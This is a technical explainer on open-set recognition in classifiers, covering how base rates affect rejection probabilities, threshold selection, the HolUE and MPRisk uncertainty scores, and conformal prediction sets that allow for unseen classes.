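Detecting unknown classes is still difficult for newer models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. It tests 21 detectors on eight supervised models, including one based on DINOv3-7B, a much larger successor to DINOv2. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, every combination of detector and model also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. For models that match images to text, adding a vocabulary of other names improved on the best logit-based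 score in six cases out of eight, by 1.4 to 8.7 points. The choice of vocabulary had a large effect, so these models also benefit from a good guess about what the unknown inputs will be.

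## Can the rejection decision carry a calibrated probability?

The probability that an input is unknown depends partly on how common unknown inputs are, so a score can rank inputs well without being a calibrated probability. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unknown inputs and 5% of known ones. If 500 of 1,000 inputs are unknown, it flags 400 unknown inputs and 25 known ones, so a flagged input is unknown 94% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 are unknown, the same detector, with the same AUROC, flags 8 unknown inputs and about 50 known ones, so a flagged input is unknown 14% of the time.

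If $\pi$ is the share of unknown inputs, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If a detector flags 80% of unknown inputs and 5% of known ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an input is unknown by 0.8/0.05, or 16. Odds of 1 to 1 become 16 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99. Someone who fitted probabilities on an equal mix of known and unknown inputs can therefore correct them for another mix, if they know the real share of unknown inputs.

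The factor of 16 also depends on which unknown classes appear. If they resemble the known classes and the detector flags only 30% of them, the factor falls to 6. If 1% of inputs are unknown, a flagged input then has a 6% chance of being unknown.

### What confidence leaves out

The probability that a photograph shows a dog is a product of two factors:

$$p(\text{dog} \mid x) = p(\text{known} \mid x)\; p(\text{dog} \mid x, \text{known}).$$

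A classifier's confidence estimates the probability of a class, assuming the input belongs to one of the known classes. The overall probability of that class is this confidence multiplied by the probability that the input belongs to a known class. If a photograph of a wolf has a 10% chance of belonging to any known class and the classifier is 98% confident in "dog", the probability of "dog" should be 9.8%. Temperature scaling on known classes can improve the confidence estimate but not the estimate of whether the input belongs to a known class.

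In May 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that high confidence means one known class fits better than the others, not that it fits well enough. They based EGUR-A, their method of checking the evidence for the predicted class, on this distinction. On photographs of aircraft, replacing a ResNet-50's features with DINOv2's raised the share of known images accepted and correctly labelled from 10% to 50%. But among unknown images with a confidence of at least 90%, the share accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. These last two figures are only loosely comparable, because each network is highly confident about a different set of images.

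These errors matter if a system sends only low-confidence cases to a person. With DINOv2 features and a confidence threshold, the bird classifier accepted 16% of all unknown images, but 44% of the unknown images on which it was highly confident.

EGUR-A ends by comparing a single score with a threshold, although Chen and colleagues blame that practice. Unlike a plain confidence score, EGUR-A's score depends on the evidence for the predicted class, as the scores in GHOST and COSTARR do. The score is not a probability. EGUR-A's threshold is set from known data, which determine how many known inputs it rejects but not how likely a rejected input is to be unknown.

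Calculating $p(\text{known} \mid x)$ requires the share of unknown inputs and their density at $x$, neither of which is known. Some researchers have concluded that Bayesian networks are unsuited to open-set recognition because the denominator in Bayes' rule can't be calculated. McDougall, Rauchas and Rafe (2025) disputed this in *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Agnostophilic Approaches*. They tuned small Bayesian networks to widen the gap between average confidence on known classes and on unknown ones, then put a threshold in the gap. For CIFAR-10, with seven known classes and three unknown, the threshold was about 70%. Dropout layers widened the gap by lowering confidence 1 to 3 points on known images and 7 to 8 points on unknown ones.

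Accuracy averaged 86.5% over several sets of small images. That figure is probably too optimistic for classes McDougall and colleagues had not looked at, because they chose the network design partly by its confidence on unknown classes. It is still possible to approximate the posterior over the weights when there are unknown classes, because its denominator involves only the training data. But the probability that an input is unknown depends on the missing terms, which a confidence threshold does not supply.

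### Setting a threshold without the real unknowns

The simplest rule uses only known data, for example by choosing the threshold that accepts 95% of held-out known inputs. This limits wrong rejections if later known inputs resemble the held-out ones, but it does not limit how many unknown inputs the rule accepts.

The alternative is to use stand-in unknown classes. For each threshold $\theta$, Cruz and colleagues calculate

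$$\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha\,\text{CCR}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{URR}(\theta),$$

where CCR is the share of known inputs accepted and correctly labelled, URR is the share of unknown inputs rejected, and $\alpha$ is usually the share of inputs that are known. The threshold with the highest value on validation data is the one that operational open-set accuracy carries over to new unknown classes.

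The best threshold depends heavily on $\alpha$, as the invented classifier from the OSCR example shows:

| Threshold | CCR | URR | OSA, half unknown | OSA, 1% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 45.0% | 89.1% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 50% | 69.0% | 87.6% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 85% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

When unknown inputs are rare, rejecting nothing is the most accurate of these choices. It may still be a bad choice if accepting an unknown input does much more harm than rejecting a known one, and a user can lower $\alpha$ to reflect this.

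A better ranking can bring little benefit once the threshold has to carry over. With the Hiera-H network and photographs of textures as the unknown inputs, PostMax had an AUROC of 93%, against 88% for plain confidence. With a threshold set on hard stand-in classes, its operational accuracy was 76.4%, against 75.6%. With easy stand-ins, the figures were 81.3% and 74.6%. Cruz and colleagues remark that harder stand-ins generally give better performance, but for PostMax this result points the other way. (The known test images also differed between the two experiments, which may explain part of the change.)

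The proportion of unknown images also changed, from about half in validation to a third in the texture tests. Operational accuracy therefore reflects both the new unknown classes and the new base rate, and we cannot tell from a low value alone which one caused it.

### Three ways to be wrong

Once the threshold is fixed, an open-set system can make three kinds of error:

- False acceptance: it gives an unknown input a known label.
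- False rejection: it rejects an input from a known class.
- Misidentification: it accepts an input from a known class but gives it the wrong label.

If a score ranked decisions, including rejections, by their chance of being wrong, a person could review the most doubtful ones. Erlygin (2024) proposed such a score, HolUE, in *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* and tested it on faces, voices, and photographs of whales and dolphins. HolUE combines two sources of doubt: an input may lie close to several known classes, or its quality may be too poor for its features to be reliable.

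HolUE scales each feature vector to length 1, which places it on a sphere. Each known class has a density that peaks around its average, and unknown inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere on the sphere. If $\beta$ is the assumed share of unknown inputs, $K$ the number of known classes and $u$ the uniform density, the probability that an input with features $z$ is unknown is

$$P_0 = \frac{\beta u}{\beta u + \frac{1-\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(z \mid i)}.$$

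The model thus assumes the missing terms of Bayes' rule. Suppose a system can recognize two people, Ann and Ben, and a photograph's features are 30 times as likely under Ann's density as under the uniform density, and 10 times as likely under Ben's. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probabilities are 71% for Ann, 24% for Ben and 5% for a stranger. Raising $\beta$ to 0.99 raises the probability of a stranger to 83%.

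HolUE computes a single score by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far these probabilities have moved from their prior values. A large divergence is supposed to indicate a safe decision. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev point out in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (September 2026) that this can rank a riskier decision as safer. For example, if five outcomes are equally likely at first and the evidence leaves two of them at 50% each, the divergence is 0.92 and the best guess is wrong half the time. If the evidence instead leaves one at 60% and the other four at 10% each, the divergence is only 0.38, even though the best guess is wrong less often, 40% of the time. HolUE corrects for such cases with a small model trained on labelled errors.

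The proposed score, MPRisk, starts from the same probabilities but adds up the risks of the decision the system made. If the system accepted the photograph as Ann, the risk of false acceptance is 5% and the risk of misidentification is 24%. If it rejected the photograph, the risk of false rejection is $1 - P_0$, or 95%.

A fourth term covers rejections of poor-quality inputs. The features of a badly blurred photograph of Ann may be far from those of both people, which makes $P_0$ close to 1 and the rejection look safe. A separate part of the network estimates how precisely the image determines its features, and MPRisk assigns a higher risk to a rejection when that precision is low.

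If the model and $\beta$ are right, the first three risks, weighted equally, add up to the probability that the decision is wrong. This sum ranked errors poorly. Tuning the weights of all four terms on labelled errors worked much better, but the weighted sum is no longer a probability.

### How well the decision scores work

The usual measure is the prediction rejection ratio. One removes decisions in order of decreasing uncertainty and tracks the F-measure of the rest. The ratio is 1 if the uncertainty score ranks the errors first, 0 if it does no better than a random order, and negative if it does worse.

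*Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, April 2026) adapted HolUE to text, using features from the language model BERT. HolUE had the best ratio in 24 of 25 comparisons with three simpler scores, each of which used only one of input quality, the known classes, or distance from the acceptance threshold. On questions from Yahoo Answers, distance from the threshold scored −0.18, worse than random. The study did not test plain confidence.

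The table adds the September results, with the system set to accept 5% of unknown faces and voices and 10% of other unknown inputs.

| Test | Confidence | HolUE (September) | MPRisk | HolUE (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, IJB-C | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| Faces, IJB-B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | – |
| Whales and dolphins | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 | – |
| Voices | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.89 | – |
| Yahoo Answers topics | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
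| News topics | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia topics | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Requests to an assistant | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Authors | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

When Erlygin and colleagues resampled the test inputs, MPRisk was clearly ahead of HolUE on five of the nine datasets and clearly behind on Yahoo Answers. But MPRisk's lead on text depends on their rerun of HolUE. By the April figures, HolUE is ahead on three of the five text datasets and within 0.02 of MPRisk on the other two. The tests look much the same in both studies, since input quality alone scored 0.19 in one and 0.18 in the other on the Wikipedia topics. The difference in HolUE's results may therefore come from how its small model was trained. On voices and one set of faces, plain confidence scored within 0.01 of MPRisk.

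A method can also have a good overall ratio but detect one type of error poorly. On Yahoo Answers, nearly all the errors were false rejections, so tuning gave most of the weight to those. MPRisk's AUROC was 0.90 for detecting false rejections but 0.20 for false acceptances, far worse than chance. Where false acceptances do serious harm, a user would have to tune the weights to reflect that harm instead.

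MPRisk can also convert its score into an error probability through a curve fitted to validation errors. The calibration error was 0.020 on the IJB-C faces, but 0.137 on whales and dolphins, 0.165 on voices and between 0.19 and 0.42 on four text datasets. HolUE had a lower calibration error than MPRisk on four of these seven datasets. On the Wikipedia topics, the average gap was 42 percentage points, which is far too large for the number to be used as a probability. All the September tests also set $\beta$ to 0.5. Erlygin and colleagues report that the ranking is robust to this choice, but $P_0$ itself is sensitive to it, as the probabilities of Ann, Ben and a stranger show.

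### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model's own probabilities are inaccurate. This guarantee requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

Each of 99 held-out examples gets a score for how badly its correct label fits the input, such as the negative of the label's predicted probability. The 90th smallest score becomes the limit. The prediction set for a new input includes every label that scores no higher than this limit. The score of the new input's correct label is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so the set includes that label at least 90% of the time.

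Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, pointed out that the last step implicitly assumes every label has already appeared in the data. Exchangeability does not ensure this. People photographed at random in a city are exchangeable, but the next person may not have been photographed before. If the next label is new with probability $\nu$, the set contains the correct label with probability at most $1 - \nu$, so a nominal 90% guarantee gives at most 50% coverage when $\nu$ is one half.

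Under exchangeability, though, one can estimate $\nu$ without seeing any of the unknown classes. Suppose 150 people appear exactly once in 1,000 photographs. Each of those 150 photographs would have shown a new person if it had come last, and every photograph was equally likely to come last. The chance that the next photograph shows a new person should therefore be about 150/1,000, or 15%. This is the classical Good–Turing estimate, which also gives the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to a new species.

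Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for every unseen label. They leave it out only if the new photograph looks clearly more familiar than those of people seen once. If $j$ of the 150 look at least as familiar as the new one, the test statistic is

$$\frac{1 + j}{1{,}001}.$$

If we leave out the joker only when this value is at most 0.05, which means $j$ is 49 or less, the chance that the next person is new and the joker is missing is at most 5%. A second test can drop all the seen labels when the person is almost certainly new. The two tests and the ordinary conformal step each get a share of the permitted error. These shares add up to 10%, so the set is right at least 90% of the time.

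On photographs of 2,000 celebrities, the standard method fell short of the 80% target when it had few reference photographs, while the new method stayed close to it. The tested version chose the shares from the data and adjusted them for the estimated number of new people. The exact guarantee holds only when the shares are fixed in advance, and fixing them produced more cautious sets.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 1% of people are new, a system can miss every one of them and still be right 90% of the time. This happened in Xie and colleagues' simulations when new labels were rarest. The method always left out the joker, so it never covered an unseen label.

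Exchangeability fails when someone has picked the classes, as in most image tests of open-set recognition. Suppose a classifier is trained on 50,000 photographs in ten chosen classes, none of which has just one photograph. The same formula then gives at most a 1 in 50,001 chance that the next image belongs to a new class, even if half the images the classifier receives in use do.
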